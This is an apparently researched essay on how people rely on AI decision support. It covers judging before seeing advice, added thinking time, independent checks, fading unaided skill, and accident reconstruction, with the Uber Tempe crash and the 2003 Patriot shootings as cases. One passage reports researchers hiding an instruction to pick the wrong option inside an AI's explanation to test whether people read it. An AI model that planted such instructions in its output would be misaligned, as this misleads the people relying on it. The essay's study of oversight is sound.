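Judging first reduces total errors as long as the AI is right less than about 94% of the time. At the invented plant, where the AI is right 95% of the time, it would produce slightly more errors in total. It could still be worthwhile if errors made when the AI is wrong do more harm than errors made when it is right. Judging first also might not actually add any errors when the AI is right.

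Other reasons for caution are that the participants were students, they answered multiple-choice questions, and half of the advice was misleading. They all saw the scenarios in the same order, so Yan can't tell whether they grew more suspicious over time. Two weeks later, the group that had judged first was correct on 47.2% of new scenarios without AI, compared with 40.8% for the group that had seen the advice first. That difference could be due to chance, so there is no good evidence yet that the procedure teaches people anything lasting.

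Earlier studies of people who judge first mostly had similar results. Spillner and colleagues cite Green and Chen (2019), who found that judging first improved the combined performance of people and AI, and Fogliato and colleagues (2022), who found in a clinical imaging study that it made people less likely to agree with the AI. Agreeing less is an improvement only when the AI is wrong. Swaroop and colleagues infer from the same imaging study that experts may pay less attention to advice once they have put effort into their own answer.

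Spillner's own data also show this drawback. The longer participants had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to switch when the AI disagreed. Participants kept a wrong first answer in about half of the cases where the AI had the right one. An operator who has spent several minutes diagnosing a fault may be just as reluctant to change the diagnosis.

### When the AI agrees

Making their own judgment first gives people something to compare with the AI's advice, so it helps most when the two differ. In Spillner's study, participants took only 54% as long over their second decision when the AI agreed with their first, and they almost never changed their answer in those cases.

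To check whether participants were reading the AI's explanations, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of them to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In all of these cases, the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice, and the participant had stopped reading after seeing that it agreed. The researchers decided that the test was badly designed, because these participants were otherwise doing the task about as well as people in a laboratory.

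This is a sensible way to save time if the person and the AI make different mistakes. But at the invented plant, an operator who judged first might well also diagnose excess feed, because the screen and the AI both rely on the frozen flow sensor. The AI would then appear to confirm the diagnosis, and the operator would probably spend even less time on it.

The record of an operator's first judgment can be misleading after an accident. It might seem to show that the operator reached the AI's conclusion independently, but it establishes only that the operator hadn't yet seen that conclusion.

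### Forcing people to reflect, and what it costs

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt a quick decision and make people think. For example, designers can have people give their own judgment before they see the system's advice, show the advice only on request, or make people wait for it. In the writing experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, questions about a plan's assumptions worked in a similar way and reduced overreliance.

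In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three such designs with a display that gave only the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Spillner and colleagues report that the forcing designs reduced overreliance more, but that participants liked them less. That dislike matters in a workplace because operators can learn to get through an irritating step without thinking. A night operator who has to pick a suspected cause 100 times a year might start clicking the first one on the list.

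Forcing also seems to help some people more than others. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Buçinca and her co-authors found that it did more for people who enjoy demanding thinking. In Swaroop and colleagues' own experiment, people who accepted a lot of bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to keep doing so in the next ten. When these people worked on hard puzzles under time pressure, they were about 70% accurate if they had to answer before seeing the advice and 55% accurate if the advice came with the puzzle. People who accepted bad advice less often did not gain significantly from answering first, and it took them longer.

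A developer could therefore build a system that asks for a first judgment only from operators who need it, or only on hard cases. Swaroop and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. They found the pattern by exploring their data after the experiment. Such a system also wouldn't help with cases it doesn't recognise as hard, such as the one with the frozen sensor.

The added time is easier to estimate. When timed, people who had to answer before seeing the advice took 55 seconds per puzzle, compared with 41 seconds for people who saw it immediately. Fourteen extra seconds is a small part of a ten-minute emergency, but it would be unacceptable when a cockpit warning leaves the pilot only a few seconds to react. A system shouldn't hide that kind of warning until the pilot has given an opinion.

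### How nuclear risk analysts count time

Industries that need to estimate the risk of human error already have methods that include time. One is SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in a 2005 manual for analysing nuclear plants. An analyst begins with a basic probability that a person will get a diagnosis or an action wrong, then adjusts it for the working conditions:

error probability = basic probability × time factor × factors for the other conditions

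The other conditions include stress, task complexity, training, procedures and equipment design. To choose the time factor, the analyst compares the time available with the time the task needs. If there isn't enough time to do the task, the analyst treats failure as certain. Barely enough time raises the error probability, and generous extra time lowers it.

This is useful because it makes the analyst ask how long the task takes as well as how long the operator has. Ten minutes is plenty for reading a screen and pressing a button, but it leaves much less spare time if the operator also needs three minutes to get a gauge reading and then has to start a pump.

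However, the manual is older than the AI systems that now advise operators, so its time factors can't be based on tests of people using their advice. None of the experiments described above tests those factors, and they may not apply unchanged to decisions made with AI advice. The method gives credit for extra time whenever it comes, but Cao and colleagues found that extra time after the advice can make people follow it more. The method also applies a single factor to every case, although extra time may have a much larger effect when the advice is wrong than when it is right.

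An analyst who uses SPAR-H for work done with AI advice should therefore estimate the error probability separately for right and wrong advice, and support both estimates with simulator tests. Otherwise the analyst could assume that operators will catch mistakes simply because they have time to.

### When four more minutes are worth it

Suppose the employer at the invented plant repeats its test of 1,000 simulated alarms, with the AI right about 900 of them. It gives one group of operators one minute to decide and another five minutes. These numbers are invented too, since no published experiment covers this range.

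| Operator errors | One minute | Five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (900 alarms) | 45 | 45 |
| AI wrong (100 alarms) | 60 | 45 |
| All 1,000 alarms | 105 (10.5%) | 90 (9.0%) |

The extra four minutes prevent a quarter of the errors made when the advice is wrong and reduce the total error rate by 1.5 percentage points. But each fault also has four more minutes to get worse, so the right action will sometimes come too late.

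Lateness does additional harm only when the operator would otherwise have got the decision right, which happens in 91% of the alarms. If the extra time raises the share of alarms in which the operator acts too late by L, and late actions are spread evenly over the alarms, it pays as long as:

0.91 × L < 1.5 percentage points, or L < about 1.6 percentage points

So if the longer deliberation made operators act too late in 16 more alarms out of 1,000, it would roughly cancel its own benefit.

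The limit is even tighter in normal operation, because the AI is right 95% of the time, which leaves fewer mistakes to catch. With the same failure rates, the extra time would cut the total error rate from 7.75% to 7.0%, so it would help only if it raised the rate of late action by less than about 0.8 percentage points. The plant has 100 such alarms a year, so one more late response a year would be too many.

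This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If errors made when the advice is wrong are much worse than the rest, the employer can accept more delay. But delay is also most harmful in fast-moving faults such as a cooling failure, so the two corrections may partly offset each other. The calculation also assumes that extra time doesn't make operators more likely to reject good advice. If errors made when the advice is right rose from 45 to 60, or from 5% to just 6.7%, the whole benefit would disappear even if no one acted late.

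The employer can avoid some of this trade-off by having operators ask for the pump-house gauge reading first and then think while the field worker walks to the gauge.

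## Which other tools and skills let an operator check the advice

To catch an AI's mistake, an operator needs evidence that the mistake hasn't affected, such as the pump-house gauge at the hypothetical chemical plant. In a hospital, this could be a drug reference, a repeat blood test or the opinion of a colleague who hasn't seen the AI's diagnosis. Operators who can still do the task without AI can also check the advice themselves, although this skill can fade when the AI does most of the work.

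### What makes a check worth having

A useful check has to be independent of the AI, take less work than redoing the whole task, and give an answer while the operator can still act on it, and operators have to actually use it.

An operator can check the gauge quickly because it tests only whether the cooling works, so the operator doesn't have to repeat the whole diagnosis. If checking a diagnosis took as long as making one, the AI would save no time, and busy operators would probably stop checking.

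The value of a check falls quickly as its errors come to coincide with the AI's. Operators at the invented plant let three of the AI's mistakes through each year. Suppose the employer gives them a second source of information that is wrong on 10 of the 100 alarms. If they use it on a share *u* of the alarms, and it repeats a share *c* of the AI's mistakes, then:

mistakes let through per year = 3 × [1 − u × (1 − c)]

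| Share of the AI's mistakes that the second source repeats | Mistakes let through if operators always use it | Mistakes let through if they use it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 0.3 | 1.65 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 |

The second source is 90% accurate in every row, so the employer couldn't judge its usefulness from accuracy alone. How consistently operators use it matters about as much as its independence. An independent source they use half the time is slightly worse than one they always use but that repeats half of the AI's mistakes.

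The calculation assumes that operators can tell which source is right when the two disagree, which may be difficult. If their errors are independent, the second source and the AI would disagree on about 14 alarms a year, and the AI would be right on 9.5 of them. An operator who always sided with the second source would therefore make more mistakes than one who always followed the AI. Disagreement from a source this inaccurate is a reason to investigate further, though a reliable gauge that contradicts the AI may justify acting at once.

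### More support in a simulated control room

An employer could try to improve checking by giving operators better alarms and procedures alongside the AI. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, compared several combinations in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 people, mostly engineering students, equally among four groups:

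| Group | Alarms | Written procedures | AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the same color | On paper | No |
| 2 | Colored by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Colored by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Colored by priority | On screen | Yes |

Each participant dealt with three equipment failures, the last of which could overheat the reactor. Afterwards, they rated how well the alarms and procedures had supported them. Group 1 rated the help in telling which alarms mattered much lower than the other groups did, averaging 2.81 after the first failure, compared with 4.27 to 4.43 in the other groups. The difference was statistically significant for all three failures. Adding AI to the on-screen procedures made no significant difference to the ratings. These ratings are weak evidence about safety, because people can feel well supported and still make the wrong decision.

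*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that several people in the AI group did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realized they had no time to follow a procedure properly.

Some participants tried to follow both the AI and the procedure, which largely repeated the same information. Participants sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI. An apparent conflict is useful only if operators can tell whether the sources really disagree. Amazu and colleagues recommend using identical terms on displays and in procedures, which would remove some false conflicts. They also suggest opening the right procedure when an operator double-clicks an alarm, which would make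 it quicker to consult.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared participants with and without AI support in the same simulated plant. Those with AI support reacted and recovered faster, followed the written procedure more closely and reported a lower workload. But the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

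Overall performance was better without the AI, but this result is hard to interpret. Abbas and colleagues define overall performance in one place by recovery time, which was shorter with the AI, and in another by how correctly participants stabilized the plant. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and their group sizes of 23 and 25 don't add up to the 47 participants they report.

The most worrying difference was in participants' awareness of what was happening in the plant. In the results reported by Abbas and colleagues, the AI group scored lower on both awareness measures, although their abstract says awareness increased. The AI group also opened fewer displays of the plant's equipment, and eye-tracking showed them looking more at the AI's suggestion than at the procedure. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), by members of the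 same team, similarly warns that awareness may fall as operators become too dependent on the system.

The comparison of awareness wasn't entirely fair, because the researchers asked the AI group some different questions, such as what the AI's suggestion was about. They also treated the AI's suggested settings as optimal, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have caught a bad suggestion. Still, an operator who has looked at fewer displays probably has less chance of noticing that something doesn't fit, so adding AI can weaken the checks that a control room already has.

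### Looking up the answer

For many office and medical tasks, a search engine is the obvious second source for checking advice. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a language model replaces the search engine. They asked 90 people to choose cars for a delivery business by comparing cargo space with length, using either an ordinary search engine, which returned links, or GPT-3.5, an older language model that answered directly.

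On the first four comparisons, about 95% of choices were correct with the language model and 92% with ordinary search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language model cut the average time per comparison from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On the fifth comparison, the model tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car, and only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again about the figures. The two groups still rated the reliability of their results about equally.

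People use a language model partly to save time, and checking everything by ordinary search would use up the time saved. Checking only the doubtful figures is faster. In a second experiment, with 120 people and the even older GPT-3, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted a measurement in red when the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the comparison the model tended to get wrong, accuracy was 26% without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting alone, and 58% when the more certain figures were also marked in green.

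Highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask the model again. But the researchers had made the second answer reliable by giving the model the correct measurements for every query in that comparison except the first. So the experiment is good evidence that a specific warning can make people check, but not that asking the same model twice is a good check. Like other uncertainty displays, the warning depended on the model assigning a low probability to its mistake.

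Search results can help people recognize made-up answers if the results are good. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had 560 people rate answers from language models from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Some saw only the answers, some also saw three Google results, and some had to run a search themselves.

| Average accuracy rating | No search results | Results shown | Own search |
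|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Answers with minor inventions | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Answers with major inventions | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search made people more skeptical of the invented answers, but only searching for themselves made them rate true answers higher. The higher ratings for true answers are encouraging, because a check that only makes people more suspicious could lead them to rely too little on good advice. The effects were modest, and even after searching, participants rated answers with minor inventions above the middle of the scale.

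About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, so participants had a good second source. Nahar and colleagues also found that people thought less of the language model when they saw search results. This might discourage developers from adding a check that would make their product safer.

### Having a check and using it

Participants in that experiment were either given search results or required to search. Outside an experiment, people usually decide whether to check, and many don't. The students who received faulty alerts while prescribing drugs had a drug reference built into the software, and the physicians in Pakistan who had AI training had conventional medical resources, but both groups still made many errors.

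Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, logged what people do when checking is optional. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could open a web search with one click or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the participants, 82 opened non-AI pages, such as ordinary websites, for every question, and 63 opened none.

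Checking seems to have depended mainly on personal habit. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and whether the chatbot was wrong made no significant difference to how much people checked. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot opened more ordinary pages, but they were also more likely to reject its correct answers.

When the chatbot was wrong, neither the number of other AI sources people opened nor the number of ordinary pages significantly predicted whether they got the right answer. Across all the questions, opening other AI sources predicted greater accuracy, but the link was significant only when the chatbot was right. The second AI source may have simply reassured people that the chatbot's answer was correct.

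The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Yazan and colleagues picked questions with confusing search results and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from those results, so anyone who searched was likely to find the same mistake. In Nahar's experiment, the search results usually contained the right answer. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but the results fit the calculation above, in which a check loses value as it repeats more of the AI's mistakes.

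The number of pages opened is also a crude measure, because it doesn't show what people read. Those who opened more pages may also have found the question harder. Only an experiment that assigned some people to check and others not to could show how much checking helped.

The 63 people who never opened an ordinary page may be the bigger concern for an employer. Telling such people that a drug reference or gauge is available would probably not change what they do. An employer could instead require the check at a fixed point in the procedure and record whether operators do it.

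### A second opinion from other AI systems

People don't have to look for a check that appears automatically. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of such a check with 72 AI-trained physicians. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

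All the physicians saw the recommendations, and half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a reliability score and a colored traffic light for each case. The reliability score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The gain was statistically significant, but the confidence interval ranges from a very small benefit to a large one. The trial can't separate the effect of the second opinion from that of the benchmark notice, because the same physicians received both.

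A bigger uncertainty is how often the three other models would make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. The researchers planted the errors in the trial, so the other models had no particular reason to repeat them. In ordinary use, models from different companies may make the same errors because they learn from much of the same text, and all of them would miss a diagnosis that depended on a test result missing from the patient's record. The trial therefore probably overstates how well the traffic light would catch ordinary errors, though it doesn't show by how much.

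Averaging the ratings can also hide a useful disagreement. If three models gave a recommendation ratings of 90%, 90% and 30%, the average would be 70%, which might look reassuring. Showing the low rating separately would give the physician a reason to investigate why it was low, but it would also produce more false alarms.

Before relying on such a cue, a hospital can measure the overlap by collecting real cases in which the main AI was wrong, running them through the other models and counting how often those models approved the mistake. This is the share *c* in the calculation. The hospital should count separately the cases in which the AI was given wrong or incomplete information, because more models reading the same record won't help with those.

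At the invented plant, three more AI systems that used the frozen flow reading would probably all approve the diagnosis of excess feed. Their approval might be worse than no check, because it could persuade the operator not to ask for a gauge reading.

### Unaided skill can fade

When an AI system breaks down or shows something odd, operators have to rely on their own skill, which they may have had little chance to practice while the AI was working.

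The closest medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) discusses a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at several medical centers. After the centers introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

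A loss of skill could explain this fall, but the study was observational, so it doesn't establish that doctors had lost any. Gan and Gan point out that changes in effort, patient mix or other conditions could also explain it. Patients examined without AI in the later period might have had fewer adenomas to find, or doctors might have become less attentive when they worked without AI. Such inattention would still be dangerous for patients, but more practice might not fix it. Testing the same doctors on the same recorded procedures before and after the introduction of AI would remove the difference in patients.

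Research on pilots makes a loss of skill more plausible. Gan and Gan cite simulator evidence that pilots who rely on automation retain their hand-control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires. Another study, of 126 airline pilots, found that recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a precise manual approach than total flying experience. Checking an AI's diagnosis depends mostly on thinking, so a veteran operator may be less prepared for it than their years of service suggest.

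Gan and Gan also explain why an employer might let this happen without being careless. Keeping people skilled takes time and money, and skill reduces errors less when a good automated checker would catch most of them anyway. An employer that weighs this against the expected errors will tend to pay for less practice as the checker improves. When the checker fails, the staff are less able to catch errors themselves.

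They illustrate this with a mathematical model:

| Errors detected | With the least informative checker | With the most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

These figures depend on the costs and learning rates that Gan and Gan assumed, and they don't describe any real workplace. In the model, the employer with the better checker stops routine practice. It starts rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails, and the gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods, which could still be too slow for an emergency. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed, but an operator with a frozen sensor doesn't know.

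The employer could instead set a minimum for how many errors its staff must be able to detect without the checker. In the model, guaranteeing at least 50% raised costs by about 15% with the best checker. The employer would also need a reserve of skill, because training takes time to work. If staff lose 10% of their skill in each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, the original skill has to survive three rounds of losses:

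starting skill = required skill / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37 × required skill

Staff would have to start about 37% above the level they need. An employer could also tolerate more false alarms during a breakdown. In the model, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lifted the best-equipped employer's initial detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%, without any additional skill. An employer could do something similar by telling operators to send for readings on weaker suspicion whenever the AI is out of service.

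Some industries already require practice. In the United States, licensed nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. If they don't, they need 40 hours of supervised work before they can resume. They also take a yearly operating test and practice responding to certain abnormal events. To fly a type of aircraft, airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in it within the previous 90 days.

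Counting an operator's hours on the job doesn't show whether they can work without automation, since they could spend every shift following the AI. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include manual flying in operations and training. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew by hand. An employer that relies on operators' unaided skill should therefore test it with the AI switched off.

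Skill also can't make up for missing evidence. At the invented plant, it would help mainly by prompting an operator to question whether the frozen flow reading was real and send someone to check the gauge.

### Choosing checks for the invented plant

The employer at the invented plant could begin by comparing the checks its operators might use for a cooling failure.

| Possible check | Would it still work if the flow sensor froze? | Time needed | Best use |
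|---|---|---|---|
| The flow reading on the screen | No, it comes from the same sensor | Seconds | Routine monitoring |
| Another AI system using the same sensor data | Probably not | Seconds | Catching mistakes in the first AI's reasoning |
| The operator's own diagnosis from the screen | Only if other readings reveal the fault | Several minutes | Working when the AI is down |
| The pump-house gauge | Yes | Up to three minutes | Testing whether the cooling works |

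The gauge is clearly the best choice for this fault, but it says nothing about most of the other faults the AI might misdiagnose. The employer should therefore go through the following steps for every fault that could injure someone:

1. List what must be true for the AI's plan to be safe, and which sensor or record the AI uses for each claim.
2. Find another source of evidence for each claim. Check that it doesn't share a sensor, power supply or data connection with the AI, and that one bad calibration couldn't affect both.
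3. Simulate the failure. Freeze the flow reading in the simulator, for example, and see which sources still reveal the cooling fault.
4. Time the check on a night shift, from the radio call to the answer. Add the time needed to act, and compare the total with the ten minutes available.
5. Decide when operators must use the check, such as whenever several alarms go off together.
6. Write down what to do if the check contradicts the AI. If running the standby pump unnecessarily does little harm, the operator should start it as soon as the gauge shows a cooling problem.
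7. Repeat the test with wrong advice. Record how often operators request the reading, how often it arrives in time and how often they act on it.
8. Have operators handle some simulated alarms with the AI switched off, at least once a year. In the employer's earlier test, unaided operators made errors on about 20% of alarms, so a clear rise above that would suggest they need more practice.

If no source passes the third and fourth steps, the employer has no usable check for that fault. A training course or an on-screen warning won't provide one. The employer would have to install another instrument, such as a second flow sensor of a different type, or change the plant so that operators have more time.

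## Reconstructing what the operator could have known after an accident

After an accident, an investigator knows that the advice was wrong and can usually work out which check would have exposed it, but the operator knew neither at the time. To judge the operator fairly, the investigator has to find out what the operator could see, how long they had and what they had learned to do.

### The order of the questions

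An investigator can take the questions in this order:

1. Recover exactly what the system displayed, and when.
2. Establish how much time the operator had left to act at each point.
3. List the other evidence within reach, and what it would have cost to consult it.
4. Find out what training and written procedures told the operator to do.
5. Put comparable operators through the same situation, without telling them how it ended.
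6. Only then ask whether this operator fell short.

Investigators who start with the last question tend to look for evidence that the operator failed and stop when they find some. They usually do find some, because almost any operator does something imperfectly during an emergency.

At the hypothetical chemical plant, investigators would use the first step to recover the AI's diagnosis and plan, and the on-screen reading that showed normal cooling flow. They would also find that nothing told the operator that the diagnosis and the reading depended on the same sensor.

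For the second step, the investigator would find that the operator had ten minutes and that the last safe moment to radio the field worker came at about minute six. It also matters whether the operator knew about the limit, because someone who thinks they have half an hour may sensibly wait to see whether the feed cut works.

The operator could have asked a field worker to read the pump-house gauge, which would have taken up to three minutes. But the employer had no rule about when to ask for a reading, so the operator broke no procedure by not asking.

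For the fifth step, suppose the investigator recruits 20 operators with similar training and experience, and hides this alarm among routine ones in a simulator. Fourteen of them follow the AI's plan and never ask for a gauge reading. With so few people, the true share of operators who would do the same could be from about 48% to 85%. Even at 48%, it would be hard to argue that almost any competent operator would have caught the mistake.

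This comparison isn't enough by itself, because if an employer has trained its whole workforce badly, what most operators do is a low standard. The investigator therefore needs the fourth step as well as the fifth. An operator who ignored a clear instruction to call for a reading would have fallen short even if most colleagues ignored it too, although the employer would then have to explain why so few operators followed its rule.

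### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know that it happened. It makes wrong advice look obviously wrong, because the investigator knows which clues mattered and can ignore the rest. The operator had to pick those clues out from many that turned out to be irrelevant.

The frozen flow reading at the invented plant is a good example. An investigator who sees that the value hadn't changed for several minutes may wonder how anyone could have missed it. Suppose the plant's records show that the reading was just as flat on 2 of the 5 nights a year when the AI is wrong, but also on 18 of the 95 nights when it is right, because the flow hardly varies in steady running. The chance that the AI was wrong, given a flat reading, was then:

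2 / (2 + 18) = 10%

So the clue that looks damning after the accident only raised the chance of a mistake from 5% to 10%. That was a good reason to ask for a gauge reading, but it didn't make the diagnosis obviously wrong. An investigator who writes that the mistake was obvious has made a factual error about what the operator knew.

Investigators can run the same calculation for any clue if they have records of the uneventful nights. As another precaution, they can give reviewers who don't know about the accident a batch of logged alarms that includes the fatal one, and ask which diagnoses they would question. If the reviewers question the diagnosis of the fatal alarm no more often than the others, the warning signs were probably weak.

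Investigators can avoid hindsight bias and still find an operator at fault. Some duties apply even when the AI's advice looks sound, such as a rule to get a gauge reading whenever several alarms go off together. An operator who skips the reading has broken that rule, even if they had no reason to think the AI was wrong.

### Records that have to exist beforehand

An investigator can't recover information that nobody saved. Some laws require logs, but an employer that wants to learn from accidents, or defend its staff fairly, needs these records in any case:

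- everything the system displayed, including empty alert lists, with times accurate to the second
- the sensor readings or documents the system used, so that investigators can tell bad input from bad reasoning
- the version of the software, its settings, and any rules for hiding minor alarms
- what the operator accepted, changed or overrode, and any request for other evidence
- the procedures in force that day, the operator's training record, and the staffing and other tasks on the shift
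- the system's past advice and whether it turned out to be right, including on days when nothing went wrong

Running the AI again after the accident is a poor substitute for a saved output, because a language model may give a different answer to the same question and the developer may have updated the system since. The clocks on different machines also need to agree, because an error of a few seconds can reverse the apparent order of a warning and an operator's response.

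Overrides are especially easy to misread if the log doesn't record the operator's reason. An operator who dismissed an alert because a colleague had already dealt with the problem looks the same in the log as one who dismissed it without reading it.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car driven by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the crash. The investigation shows how much good records can establish, although the system was driving the car rather than advising a driver.

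| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
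| About 1 | | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The system discarded its record of Herzberg's movement each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, and they relied on the operator to step in.

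The tablet beside Vasquez displayed the route and the car's movement. It gave her nothing to respond to in the 19 minutes before the crash, and her first warning from the system came a fifth of a second before impact. If the system had been her only source of information, nobody could reasonably have expected her to prevent the crash.

But Vasquez could also see the road through the windshield. Four days later, police repeated the scene at night with an officer in dark clothing holding a bicycle in Herzberg's place, and the officer driving the car could see the stand-in from 637 feet away. That driver was going 5 mph and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver would probably not have noticed Herzberg from that far away. Herzberg appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see considerably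 further than the video shows. Anyone who judged Vasquez from the video alone would therefore have underestimated her chances of seeing Herzberg.

The NTSB also considered where a careful driver would have been looking. When the system first detected Herzberg, the car was still finishing a curve, and drivers in a curve don't usually scan beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact. The investigators concluded from this and from braking tests that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time.

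Their estimate seems cautious. They allowed the full 2.1 seconds that the car takes to stop, but a car braking that hard from 44 mph stops in about 70 feet, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. An attentive driver may therefore have had about a second longer to start braking.

Uber required operators to watch the road, keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and stay off their phones. Its three-week training course included dummies that simulated people crossing unexpectedly. Vasquez had completed the course and driven the route 73 times with the system in control. According to records from the companies that supplied video to her phone, her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no interaction. An inward-facing camera recorded her looking down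 for 34% of the time the car was moving.

The investigators judged what Vasquez could have done by comparison with a hypothetical attentive driver. That is a fair test of whether the crash was avoidable, but a weaker guide to how ordinary operators behave on their 74th trip. Uber's records give some indication of how they behaved. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and they fired nine and retrained the other nine. Many more operators may have broken it, because managers seldom reviewed the videos unless somebody had reported a problem. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

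The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency describes Vasquez's distraction both as deliberate and as a typical effect of automation complacency. Both may be right, since someone can knowingly break a rule because months of uneventful trips have made it seem pointless.

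The agency's finding of "probable cause" does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages over the accident. In a separate criminal case, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Uber faced no criminal charges, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023).

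An investigator can conclude without hindsight that the operator fell short, because watching a television show would have been wrong on any of her earlier trips too. That doesn't mean her conduct was the only thing worth fixing. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 variations of the crash with its standard automatic braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber disabled that braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

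### The Patriot shootings in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defense system that tracks aircraft and missiles and shoots down those it classifies as hostile. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it picks out targets and a person decides whether to fire, so it acts as decision support. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, a person confirmed a target that the system had misidentified.

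During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Defense Science Board (2005), a review by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, found that the system had classified one aircraft, a British Tornado jet, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile.

The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which had access to the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and US witnesses. The battery's crew had a track that their system classified as an anti-radiation missile, and they had received no reply identifying the aircraft as friendly. Military aircraft carry equipment that sends this reply when it receives a coded radio query. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's equipment had probably lost power, although it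 appeared to the aircraft's crew to be working.

A missing reply was weak evidence that a target was hostile, although it looked like independent confirmation. The Defense Science Board found that the identification equipment performed very poorly in the war and had done so in many training exercises. The crew would have needed to know this to weigh the missing reply correctly.

Other evidence was hard for the crew to get. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, describes the crew as inexperienced and lacking direct communications. More generally, the Defense Science Board found that air-defense systems shared little information and a battery's link to its own headquarters was sometimes weak.

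The press report calls the decision "split-second" but doesn't give a measured time. The board's public summary gives no times for either shooting, and its full report is classified. Without those times, an outsider can't tell whether the crew could have questioned the system's classification.

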